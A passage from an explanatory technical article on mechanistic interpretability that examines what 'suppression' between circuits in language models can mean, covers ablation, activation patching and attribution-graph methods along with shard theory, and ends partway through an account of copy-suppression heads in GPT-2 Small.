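# Competing and mutually suppressing circuits inside language models: the mechanistic evidence

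## What it means for parts of a language model to compete

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Many components inside the network contribute to each score, some raising it and others lowering it. In mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts, a circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. Two circuits compete when they push the model toward incompatible outputs, such as answering a question and declining to answer it.

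People often say in such cases that one circuit suppresses the other. "Suppresses" can refer to at least four different relations, and one of them holds in every model that uses a softmax to turn scores into probabilities, so finding it is uninformative. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the model works.

### From text to scores

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes which token it is and where it stands in the text. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position, a running total to which every layer adds its output. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a channel shared by all the components, each of which reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. For example,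 the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a stream 4,096 numbers wide.

A layer contains a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information from one position to another. The MLP works on one position at a time, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as enriching the stream with new concepts. Each of the MLP's many neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and outputs little or nothing when that sum is low.

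An attention head has two parts. Its QK circuit (for query and key) decides which positions the head reads from, and its OV circuit (for output and value) decides what the head writes once it attends there. Researchers usually credit this split to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the words "The capital of France is", one head's QK circuit might pick out "France", and its OV circuit might then write a vector that raises the score of "Paris". Following *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), the output of a head at position i is

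Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · W_OV, summed over all positions j up to and including i.

Here xⱼ is the stream at position j, W_OV is a matrix that is fixed after training, and aᵢⱼ is the share of attention from position i to position j. The QK circuit sets these shares, which are never negative and add up to one.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix, W_U, which yields one score per token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Only the stream at the last position matters for the next token, because only that position has access to the whole text. And since components do nothing to the stream except add to it, the logits split into a sum:

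logits = W_U · (embedding) + W_U · (output of first head) + … + W_U · (output of last MLP).

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) decomposes the stream in the same way for a model with attention heads and no MLPs, and MLPs only add more terms. Most models also rescale the stream just before unembedding, so the split is exact only if one holds the scale fixed. Researchers can use this decomposition to calculate how much a single head in layer 20 raised or lowered the logit of "Paris", and much of the evidence on competition starts from such calculations.

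A final function, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to one.

Heads and neurons are parts of the architecture, but they often don't correspond to any concept a person would recognise. Researchers therefore also work with features, which are directions in a model's activations that respond to an interpretable property of the text, such as a language or a named city. A feature's label is a hypothesis, and sometimes a poor one. *The Story So Far*, a commentary on the field, gives the example of a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring passage, or to text with no logical connection. A claim that a "refusal feature" opposes a "helpfulness feature" depends on both labels being right.

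### Four relations that look like suppression

Two components of a language model can have opposing effects on its output without affecting each other. Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" and another subtracts 2, for a net gain of 1. If a researcher deletes the first head and the second still subtracts exactly 2, their contributions were opposed, but the heads did not affect each other. Two components can also write vectors to the residual stream that cancel, leaving no signal from them for a later component to read, without either one reducing the other's output.

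One component inhibits another when its activity lowers the other's activity. This can happen even though components only add to the residual stream, because a neuron outputs about zero when its weighted sum is negative. For example, a neuron whose weighted sum is 2 would be active. If an earlier component writes something to the stream that shifts the sum by −3, the total becomes −1 and the neuron's output drops to about zero. Later components then don't receive what the neuron would have contributed.

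The architecture limits which components can inhibit which others. Information moves only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones, so a component in layer 5 can inhibit one in layer 9, but not the other way round. Two heads in the same layer cannot affect each other until the model has produced a token and taken it in as new input. Two single heads therefore cannot directly inhibit each other as two nerve cells can. Mutual suppression in the strict sense requires either circuits that each span several layers or a path through text the model has already written.

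In the third relation, an earlier component changes where a head attends. It does this by changing what the head's QK circuit reads from the residual stream, either at the attending position or at the positions it might attend to. Attention shares also come from a softmax, so modest changes in the scores can matter a lot. If two candidate positions score 4 and 1, the first receives about 95% of the attention; if its score falls to 1, it receives half. The head's OV circuit is unchanged and its total output may be just as large, but more of that output now comes from a different position. Whether this counts as inhibition depends on whether one measures how much the head writes or what it writes, which is one reason to treat it as a separate relation.

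Tokens also compete in a trivial sense, because softmax makes their probabilities sum to 1. If "yes" and "no" are the only candidates and both have a logit of 2, each has a probability of 50%. If the logit of "yes" rises to 3, the probability of "no" falls to 27%, even though its own logit hasn't changed. So a drop in a token's probability is not evidence that any component lowered its logit. Researchers often report the difference between two logits instead, which is better because other tokens don't affect it. But a change in that difference doesn't show whether one logit rose or the other fell, so one also has to look at each logit separately.

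The sum of logits can show the trivial case and opposed contributions, but it cannot establish that one component inhibits another. That requires experiments that change one component and measure how the other responds.

### Values that bid

Two heads can push the prediction of "Paris" in opposite directions because the text contains conflicting clues, without either head embodying a preference. The larger claim, about values, comes from shard theory, a research programme in AI alignment that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started. Their 2022 post "The shard theory of human values" applies the theory to how people form values. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), the post treats human values as influences on decisions, formed by reinforcement and activated by particular contexts. For example, when a person tells a joke and sees a friend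 smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell the joke. Similar situations later activate the same influence, which Pope and Turner call a shard. The Alignment Forum's entry on the theory, by Udell and Noosphere89, applies the term to artificial networks as well as biological ones.

Pope and Turner give the example of a baby with a "juice-shard". The baby has tasted juice, found it rewarding, and now has circuitry that becomes active around juice pouches. Other shards pull toward toys or nearby adults. The baby has to settle on one plan, so something must combine these pulls, and Pope and Turner find it useful to regard this process as bidding. The juice-shard bids for plans that lead to juice and perhaps against plans that don't. It bids in whatever way made juice more likely in the past, such as by bringing up a memory of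 juice. The bids go to a planning process, and the shards themselves need not plan.

Turner later made the picture more concrete and messier. He broke a fondness for candy down into rules such as "if candy is in the centre of view, grab it" and "if hungry and candy is obtainable, make getting it a subgoal", and imagined a few thousand such rules underlying a single value. Deleting many of them, or changing how strongly some respond, would probably not stop the person from valuing candy.

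The theory is much less specific about the bidding itself, and does not define what form a bid takes, how much weight each shard has or how the bids combine into an action. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, a later study of a network that solves mazes, still lists the mechanistic definition of a shard as an open question. Shard theory also includes claims about human genetics, reward schedules and much else, but the claim about bidding is the one that bears on circuits. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* sensibly recommends judging the claims one at a time.

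A stripped-down version of it, for an agent with no memory and no model of the world, fits on one line:

probabilities of actions = softmax( Σᵢ sᵢ(o) · bᵢ(o) ).

Here o is what the agent observes, bᵢ(o) is the bid of shard i (a score for each possible action), and sᵢ(o) is how strongly the observation activates that shard. The formula closely resembles the sum of logits above, but this is weak evidence for the bidding picture, because the architecture makes every transformer's logits a sum of contributions, whatever the model has learned. The bidding picture is informative only if the terms of the sum can be grouped into values.

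A second gap between the theory and language models is that shards form through reinforcement, while a language model gets most of its training from predicting text. Reinforcement usually comes later and in smaller amounts. Many of the model's components will have been useful for prediction and have no connection to any outcome the model might be said to favour.

### What the bidding picture predicts

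Shard theorists did not write down tests for language models, but four follow fairly directly from the formula.

The same competing parts should influence a model's output in different situations. If a model has something like a value of honesty, the components that push toward honest answers about its own mistakes should overlap with those that push toward honest answers about a user's essay, and a researcher should be able to weaken them without badly damaging the rest of the model's behavior. The thousands of small rules Turner describes make this hard to test, because the value need not correspond to any single head or feature, so failing to find one is only weak evidence against it. But the prediction can't fail if researchers may gather any collection of components after the fact and call it a value. It becomes testable when they identify the components in one set of situations and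 then test them in another.

A shard's strength should vary with context, since sᵢ depends on what the agent observes. A caution shard, for example, should be more active when the request is for a poison recipe than when it is for a cake recipe. Such variation is weak evidence by itself, because almost any component's activity depends on the input, and a model with one unified ranking of outcomes would also act differently in different contexts.

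Next, the balance should shift gradually when someone strengthens or weakens either side. Suppose helpfulness adds 2 to the score for complying with a request and caution adds 3 to the score for refusing. If those are the only two options, the model complies 27% of the time. Multiplying helpfulness's contribution by 1.5 makes the odds even, and doubling it raises compliance to 73%. Weakening caution should produce a similar curve. If caution were a veto instead, strengthening helpfulness would have no effect until the veto failed, and then the behaviour would flip. Researchers have to measure the shift in logits or probabilities, because a model that always outputs its top-scoring token will flip abruptly even when the scores change smoothly. A gradual shift also doesn't prove that two parts are competing, since pushing a network's activations along an arbitrary direction can change its output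 gradually too.

The hardest requirement is that the components track an outcome. In shard theory, shards attach to things in the agent's model of the world, such as juice, and not to the sight of a particular pouch. Similarly, a supposed refusal value in a language model may merely raise the logit of "Sorry" or produce an apologetic tone. One test is to ask "Shall I go ahead?" in one prompt and "Shall I stop?" in another. A component that favours stopping should raise "no" in the first and "yes" in the second. It should also favour stopping in other languages, and when the model acts by running a command instead of writing a reply. Tracking an outcome and recurring across situations would together distinguish a value from ordinary word prediction, so experiments on values need to show both to be strong evidence.

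None of these four involves inhibition, so a model in which no value inhibits another could still fit the bidding picture. In the formula, each shard's strength depends on the situation and not on other shards' bids, and the bids are added together. Evidence that one value's components lower the activity of another's would therefore be an additional, stronger finding, because it would mean that training had built a connection between the two. Such inhibition could also prevent the gradual shift, because a value that shuts another off completely acts as a veto.

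## How inhibition between components is detected

Only an experiment can show that one component inhibits another, but researchers often begin by calculating what each component contributes to the output, which takes less compute. Studies that stop at this calculation can conclude that one component inhibits another when the two only push the output in opposite directions.

### Contributions in a single run

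The cheaper calculation is direct logit attribution. A researcher runs the model once on a prompt, saves the vector that each component adds to the residual stream at the last position, and compares it with the unembedding vectors of two rival next tokens, t and u:

contribution of component c = (w_t − w_u) · (output of c) / σ.

Here w_t and w_u are the rows of W_U for the two tokens, and σ is the factor by which the model rescales the stream.

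Suppose head A, in layer 5, contributes +3 to the difference between "yes" and "no", head B, in layer 9, contributes −2, and everything else cancels out. The model then favours "yes" by 1. A and B have opposite effects on this prompt, but B might contribute −2 whatever A does. The calculation also misses indirect influence. A head in layer 2 might contribute zero itself but cause A to be active.

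### Removing one component and remeasuring the other

To test by ablation whether component A inhibits component B, a researcher runs the model again without A's output, lets all later layers recompute, and recalculates B's contribution.

| B's contribution without A | Logit difference without A | Change from +1 | Relation between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | −3 | Opposed contributions only |
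| 0 | 0 | −1 | B was responding to A |
| −4 | −4 | −5 | A was inhibiting B |

If B's contribution falls to 0, A was exciting B. This would happen if B were a head that lowers the logit of whatever earlier heads have promoted. The first calculation makes such a pair look like rivals, although B is active only because A is. The result shows that A inhibits B only if B's contribution strengthens to −4. The researcher has to measure B directly, because the model's output would also drop by 5 if A had been exciting a third head that contributed +2.

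B's contribution can grow in magnitude without B becoming more active. Removing A can shrink the residual stream, and the model then divides by a smaller σ, which enlarges every remaining contribution. If σ drops by 10%, B's −2 becomes about −2.2 although B writes exactly the same vector, so careful researchers hold σ at its original value. They also check where B attends, because a head that has switched its attention to another position can contribute more to this logit difference without writing more in total.

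Zero ablation replaces A's output with a vector of zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with A's average output over many prompts. Suppose A writes 5 units in some direction on a typical prompt and 6 on this one. Zero ablation removes all 6, including a constant 5 that later layers have always received, so B might jump because that constant is missing. Mean ablation removes only the 1 unit specific to this prompt, but the average may be a vector that A never writes. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from Anthropic, cites a finding by Miller and colleagues that measures of how faithfully a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour are very sensitive to seemingly minor details of the ablation.

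### Borrowing an activation from another run

Activation patching replaces A's output with one that A really produced, but on a different prompt. A researcher might run the model on "Is Paris in France?" and "Is Paris in Spain?", then repeat the first run with A's output from the second. The effect on B is

(B's activity on the first prompt, with A's output from the second) − (B's activity on the first prompt).

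The replacement is less artificial than zeros, but it tests only the part of A's output that differs between the France and Spain runs. If A writes the same vector in both runs, patching it changes nothing, even if A strongly inhibits B.

With either method, a change in A also affects later components. B might become more active because A inhibited it directly, or because A excited some head C in layer 7 that inhibited it. To distinguish these cases, the researcher uses path patching, which changes A's output only in the input to B and holds everything in between at its original value. If B still becomes more active, the connection runs directly from A to B.

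In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found that planning features in open Qwen-3 models acted largely through later features, so direct logit attribution would have missed much of their influence. They used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" if the model is going to say "accountant". Features representing "accountant" were already active before the article. Setting such features to zero made the correct article less likely in "an" examples that a model had got right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in those it had got wrong. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, the effects were much weaker, and amplification did harm as often as it helped.

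### Turning a component up and down

Ablating A gives only one comparison, but multiplying A's output by a factor α gives a curve, with the normal run at α = 1 and zero ablation at α = 0. If A inhibits B in proportion to its own strength, B in the example contributes −4 at α = 0, −3 at α = 0.5, −2 at α = 1 and 0 at α = 2. Such a curve is better evidence of inhibition than a single jump after an ablation, because a component that only reacts to damage would not be expected to weaken as A gets stronger.

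Researchers can do the same with a feature. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, write the operation as

h ← h + (v − z) · d,

where h is the residual stream, z is the feature's current activation, v is the value the researcher wants and d is the direction that the feature writes to.

Many experiments multiply a feature's activation by a negative factor instead of setting it to zero. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, usually set features to the opposite of their normal activation (α = −1). The features in these studies are never negative in an ordinary run, so this puts the model in a state it would not reach by itself. If feature A lowers B's input by 3, removing A raises that input by 3, but inverting A raises it by 6. Half of that rise is excitation that A never normally provides. Experiments with negative factors can therefore confirm the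 direction of an effect but exaggerate the strength of the original inhibition.

### Reading the weights

All of these experiments depend on the prompt, whereas a model's weights are the same for every prompt. For a single head, the product

W_U · W_OV · e_s

gives the amount by which attending to token s raises or lowers the logit of each token in the vocabulary, where e_s is the embedding of s. If the entry for s itself is negative for most tokens, the head lowers the score of words that it attends to. The matching product for the QK circuit, e_q · W_QK · e_k, gives the pull that a position holding token q exerts toward one holding token k. Both products treat the stream as if it held nothing but token embeddings, which is true only before the first layer. They also say nothing about how often the head attends to s in real text.

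Detecting connections between features requires a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates an MLP using few active features. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it writes to the residual stream. The virtual weight between two features is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. If this weight is negative, the earlier feature, when active, pushes the later one toward inactivity.

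Unfortunately, there are far more features than dimensions in the stream, so almost any two features have some weight between them, even if they never occur in the same text. Ameisen and colleagues looked up the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games and found many connections that had no clear relation to games. They got more sensible results after adjusting for how often the features are active together:

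adjusted weight = (virtual weight) × E[a_s · a_t] / E[a_t],

where a_s and a_t are the two activations and E is an average over many texts. But this correction is badly suited to inhibition. If feature s always switches feature t off, the product a_s · a_t is always zero, and so is the adjusted weight. The most complete inhibition disappears from the results, a problem that Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge.

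### Signed edges in attribution graphs

An attribution graph uses the same features to describe what happens on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLPs with transcoder features and add back whatever the transcoders get wrong, so that the output is unchanged. They also freeze each head's attention shares and the rescaling factors at their values for that prompt. The input to each feature then becomes a simple sum, apart from a constant:

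edge from s to t = a_s · w_st, and input to t = sum of all edges into t.

The edge weight w_st covers every direct route from s to t, including routes through attention heads. If a feature receives edges of +4, +1 and −3, its total input is 2, and it would be 5 without the source of the negative edge. A negative edge between two features is a direct estimate of inhibition, which a list of contributions to the logits cannot provide.

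A negative edge from a feature to a logit means that the feature lowers the score of that output token. Ameisen and colleagues had a model complete a sentence about the sport that Michael Jordan plays. Features related to basketball had positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit. The negative edges are not evidence that these features made any football feature less active.

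Two features can also oppose each other through their effects on a third. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied attribution graphs to FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that turns noise into a picture in four steps. When asked for a white stop sign, the model tends to draw a red one. In the graph, features associated with stop signs raised the input of an image feature for red, while features for the requested colour lowered it, and the stop-sign features had the larger effect. This pattern can occur without either group weakening the other.

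These graphs are hypotheses about the original model, because the transcoders might produce the same output through a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues checked them by ablating features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also applied the same disturbance to the graph's simplified model and to the original. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. An inhibitory edge between neighbouring layers is therefore more trustworthy than one that spans half the network.

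Full graphs can have millions of edges, so researchers keep only the most influential nodes, ranked by the absolute size of their edges. A feature that raises a logit by 5 through one path and lowers it by 5 through another ranks highly even though its net effect is zero. A high rank therefore does not measure how much a feature suppresses anything.

### Inhibition that works through attention

Since these graphs freeze attention, they omit a common way for one component to affect another, which is to change where a head attends. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of this gap. They write the stream at the attending position and at the attended position as two sums of features, and multiply them out:

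attention score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ · aⱼ · (vᵢ · W_QK · vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors.

Each term belongs to a pair of features, with feature i active at the attending position and feature j at the attended one. Their directions are vᵢ and vⱼ. A negative term means that the pair makes the head less likely to attend to that position. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach, splitting the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable parts and explaining high scores by features that line up within those parts.

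Kamath and colleagues used their method to examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, answers whether the colour of a banana is yellow. They found one set of heads that attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set that does so when they don't. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the first set's attention scores and lowered the second's, while "red" and "banana" did the opposite. When they strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in these heads' input, attention shifted from the first set to the second and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished a correct sum from an incorrect one.

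The two sets of components push toward incompatible answers in more than one task, but this doesn't show that either set inhibits the other. Both respond to the same features with opposite signs, so one would go up when the other goes down even without inhibition. Detecting inhibition would require silencing one set while leaving its inputs alone, then checking whether the other changes.

An attention head can attend less to a position whose score hasn't changed, because another position's score has risen, so a researcher has to compare the terms at all the candidate positions. Kamath and colleagues could do this by hand but had no automatic way to pick out the inhibitory effects that mattered.

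### What "mutual" suppression can mean

In the worked example, B is in a later layer than A, so it cannot inhibit A within a single forward pass, which is one run of the model from text to scores. If ablating B seems to change A, either the text changed between runs or the code has a mistake.

Two groups of components can inhibit each other if their layers alternate. Suppose one group has heads in layers 5 and 12, and another has heads in layers 9 and 15. The head in layer 5 can inhibit the one in layer 9, which can in turn inhibit the one in layer 12. To show mutual inhibition, a researcher must test each direction separately. The researcher also needs a reason to count the heads in layers 5 and 12 as one group, such as evidence that they respond to the same situations and push toward the same output. Without that reason, the researcher has found only a chain of one-way effects.

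On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues found that features for Copenhagen activated a feature for Denmark, and that the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other over several layers. They could see this only with a separate transcoder for each layer. Their preferred tool, the cross-layer transcoder, lets a feature write to all later layers at once, and it merged the repeated steps. It could presumably hide mutual inhibition in the same way, so the absence of mutual inhibition from a cross-layer graph is weak evidence that the model has none.

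The other route is through text that the model has written. If B makes the model more likely to start its reply with "Sorry", that word becomes part of the input to A, in layer 5, when the model computes the next token. A researcher can check for this by ablating B while forcing the model to produce the same words as before. If A no longer changes, the effect ran through the text. Such an effect can matter a great deal for behaviour, but it needs no internal connection from B to A, because a user could have the same influence by typing "Sorry" into the reply.

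### How the experiments go wrong

Models often compensate for damage, which researchers call self-repair. The second row of the table shows a simple case. Removing A takes away its 3 but also B's −2, so the logit difference falls by only 1 and A looks much less important than it was. Some self-repair comes from heads that lower the scores of words already in the text, which the next section covers. In other cases a backup head takes over. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on 3 to 10% of heads to stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from repeating a name it had just read. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads had been compensating whenever earlier ones stopped attending.

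Backup heads also complicate the interpretation of inhibition. If a head C contributes nothing while A is present and +2 once A is removed, then A was inhibiting C by the usual definition. But this is not evidence of competition, because both heads push toward "yes".

An ablation can also push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, where components may respond in ways unrelated to their ordinary function. The usual safeguard is to disrupt other components equally and compare the results. Hanna and Ameisen found that zeroing randomly chosen features occasionally hurt performance too, but amplifying random features didn't improve it. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran this kind of control on a larger scale with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They suppressed the features for one American state, its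 capital and another of its cities, amplified those for another state, and checked whether the model now named the second state's capital. It did so for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% when they used random features, equal in number and drawn from the same layers, and 4.2% when they used features chosen only for their influence in the graph. Disturbance alone can't explain this gap, and studies of inhibition would be more convincing if they routinely included such controls.

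Freezing attention affects intervention experiments as well as graphs. Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention fixed in their interventions, so a component that works by steering an attention head away from a position would have had no edge in the graph and no effect in the experiment meant to check the graph. Birardi and Paulo let attention change freely, which they argue makes a positive result stronger, because with frozen attention some direct effects follow from the test's setup.

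An attribution graph normally includes only features that are active on the prompt, so it omits any feature that has been completely suppressed. This is its most serious gap for studying inhibition. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names switch off features for declining to answer, so the graph of a confident answer doesn't show the declining features. Anthropic's researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Mazur and colleagues address the problem by explaining a feature's input instead of its activation. A feature with inputs of +2 and −3 has an activation of zero, but its total input is −1, and the −3 can still be traced to its source. The researcher must still know which of the millions of inactive features to examine.

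Transcoders also tend to split one concept into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. If ten fragments of a concept jointly inhibit B, removing one may leave B almost unchanged, leading researchers to wrongly conclude that the concept does not inhibit B. Researchers therefore group related features by hand. But Ameisen and colleagues generally try to group features that affect later features in the same direction, so inhibition may look more consistent between groups than it is between individual features.

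Summing effects over token positions can also hide inhibition. If a source lowers a target's input by 2 at one position and raises it by 2 at another, the total is zero. Mazur and colleagues warn about such cancellations in their own graphs. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) make the related criticism that existing methods assume a circuit is the same at every position.

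### Which sign means inhibition

Even a sound experiment can mislead if readers misunderstand its signs. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, reports that 80.1% of the connections in one network are "inhibitory". The network, Geneformer, is a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells instead of text. Kendiukhov removed 120 features one at a time, in 200 cells, and measured how the features in later layers responded:

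change = (target's activation after removing the source) − (target's activation before).

Kendiukhov calls a connection inhibitory when this change is negative, meaning the target becomes less active without the source. This is usually called excitation, and it corresponds to B falling to 0 in the worked example. Kendiukhov's own explanation, that later features lose activity because they depended on the one removed, fits this reading. One of the "inhibitory" connections runs from DNA repair to the response to DNA damage, and Kendiukhov writes that the first drives the second. The signs are the reverse of those in an attribution graph, where a source that lowers its target has a negative edge and removing it produces a positive change.

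Candidates for inhibition in the usual sense are therefore among the other 19.9%, which the study labels "excitatory" but correctly describes as released from suppression. In scGPT, a second model of the same kind, they make up 34.5%. These figures may be too high. Kendiukhov identified features with sparse autoencoders that keep only the 32 most active of Geneformer's 4,608 features per layer and set the rest to zero. If removing a source pushes one feature out of the top 32, another takes its place and appears to have been released, although nothing in Geneformer was suppressing it. Measuring the activations before that cut-off would show how often this happens.

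Mazur and colleagues use the ordinary convention and found a more plausible suppressor. In the graph of a cat feature in FLUX.1[schnell], a feature that responds to the word "dog" has many negative edges. They proposed that this feature keeps cats out of pictures of dogs, and tested this on 12 scenes with three random starting points each. People labelled the images without knowing which intervention had produced them. Inverting the suppressor alone on dog prompts produced no cats in 36 images. Suppressing the features for dogs removed the dog in 29 of the 36 images but produced only one cat. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 13 of the 36.

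This result would be expected if the suppressor held the cat features down and something also had to displace the dog. But the comparison is confounded. The combined test suppressed the dog features less (α = −20 instead of −60), as Mazur and colleagues point out, so the picture may have stayed intact enough for another animal to appear. It also set the suppressor to α = −30, which does far more than switch it off and could itself push toward a cat. A stricter test would set the suppressor to zero on a dog prompt, leave everything else unchanged and measure the input to the cat feature.

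## Attention heads that suppress copied words

The best-understood suppressors inside a language model are two attention heads in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model with 117 million parameters. Researchers noticed them because the heads lower the score of the correct answer in a task the model does well.

### A name task in GPT-2 Small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of them, such as "After Mary and John went to the park, John gave a ball to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the wrong one is "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task to study the model's mistakes,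 reports an accuracy of 79.7%, presumably because it requires the right name to have a higher logit than every other token, not just the other name.

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. Four "S-inhibition heads" (S for subject) carry this information to the last position, where three "name mover heads" attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Despite their label, the S-inhibition heads mainly change where the name movers attend. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' output with one that marked "Mary" as the repeated name, in both identity and position, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, and the name movers attended to "John" and copied it instead.

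Two more heads, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) and L11H10 (layer 11, head 10, with layers and heads both counted from zero), had a large direct effect on the logits in the wrong direction. Like the name movers, they attend to "Mary", but their output lowers that name's logit instead of raising it. To check this on names in general, Wang and colleagues fed 1,000 names through each head's OV circuit. For the name movers, the input name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For L10H7 and L11H10, with the sign of the output flipped, the input name was in the top five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) later sorted the five heads into the same two groups using only their weights.

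Wang and colleagues called the two heads "negative name movers" and speculated that they help the model hedge. Training minimises the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a confident mistake produces a very large loss. Their hypothesis didn't explain how the heads work or show whether they do anything outside the name task.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. The negative name movers pushed less against "Mary", and one of them, L10H7, even began to push slightly towards it. This suggests that these heads do not simply oppose the correct name, since they would then have kept opposing it.

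### How L10H7 works

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined L10H7 on ordinary web text and found that it does much the same thing almost everywhere. Given the prompt "All's fair in love and", components before layer 10 favour "love" as the next word, since it has already appeared and words that appear once tend to appear again. At the position of "and", L10H7 attends back to "love" because the model is currently predicting it. The head then writes a vector to the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love", and "war" becomes the top prediction. Without the head, the model continues with "love and love".

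McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. It happens when earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, and a head attends to that occurrence and lowers the word's score. In other examples from their web text, the head lowers the score of "Adobe" in a sentence about "easy-to-guess Adobe" passwords, and of a second "cocaine" in a sentence about a haul of cocaine and alcohol.

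The name task is then a special case in which the copied word happens to be right. The name movers predict "Mary", which is in the text, so L10H7 lowers the word's score as it would for any other copied word, but not enough to change the model's answer.

The same account covers heads, reported by Anthropic researchers in 2022, that do the opposite of induction heads. Induction heads, which many models contain, continue repeated text. If B followed A earlier, they raise the score of B after the next A, while the opposing heads lower it. McDougall and colleagues scored heads in several models on repeated strings of random tokens and on the name task. Heads that lowered the copied token in one tended to lower it in the other, and L10H7 ranked first in GPT-2 Small on both. Random tokens have no grammar or indirect objects, so this is fairly good evidence that the head's behavior is not specific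 to names.

McDougall and colleagues tested how often copy suppression explains what head L10H7 does in practice. They sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head mattered most, which accounted for half of its total benefit. They counted a case as copy suppression if a word from the text was among the ten most likely predictions just before the head, was one of the two words the head attended to most, and was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. In the sample, 80% of cases met all three conditions.

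### Evidence from the weights

All of this is about behaviour on particular texts. McDougall and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in the head's weights.

For the OV circuit, they computed how attending to a token s changes the logit of every token in the vocabulary:

W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(e_s).

This is the product from the previous section, except that the output of the first MLP replaces the raw embedding e_s. In GPT-2 Small, that output is a better guide to which token stands at a position. If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, the entry for s itself should be among the most negative of the roughly 50,000 entries. It was one of the ten most negative for 84.70% of tokens and in the bottom 5% for 98.86%. The exceptions were mostly function words such as "of", "the" and "to".

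The 84.70% figure comes from an artificial situation in which the head attends to a single position that holds only one token. The figure was similar in real text, where a word that received more than 10% of L10H7's attention was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases. Often another token was suppressed even more, and in 90% of those cases it was a closely related word, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". McDougall and colleagues therefore suspect that the head suppresses a word together with its variants.

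The QK circuit has to match a word the model is about to predict with the same word earlier in the text. To test this, McDougall and colleagues used a token's unembedding vector as the query, as if the model were predicting that token, and computed its attention score with each token in the vocabulary as the key. For 95.72% of tokens, the highest-scoring key was the token itself.

McDougall and colleagues checked whether the head attends from a word to earlier copies of that word, such as from "and" to an earlier "and", regardless of what the model predicts. The head might do this because GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. When they used the current token as the query instead of the predicted one, the match was much weaker.

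### How much of the head's effect this explains

The figure usually quoted from this work is that copy suppression explains 76.9% of L10H7. It comes from an ablation that removes everything the head does except copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues kept the contributions of only the 5% of attended words that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with averages. From the contributions they kept, they then retained only the part that lowers the attended word's own logit. In the running example, this leaves only the contribution from "love" that lowers the logit of "love".

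They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

effect explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression left) / D(head's direct effect removed).

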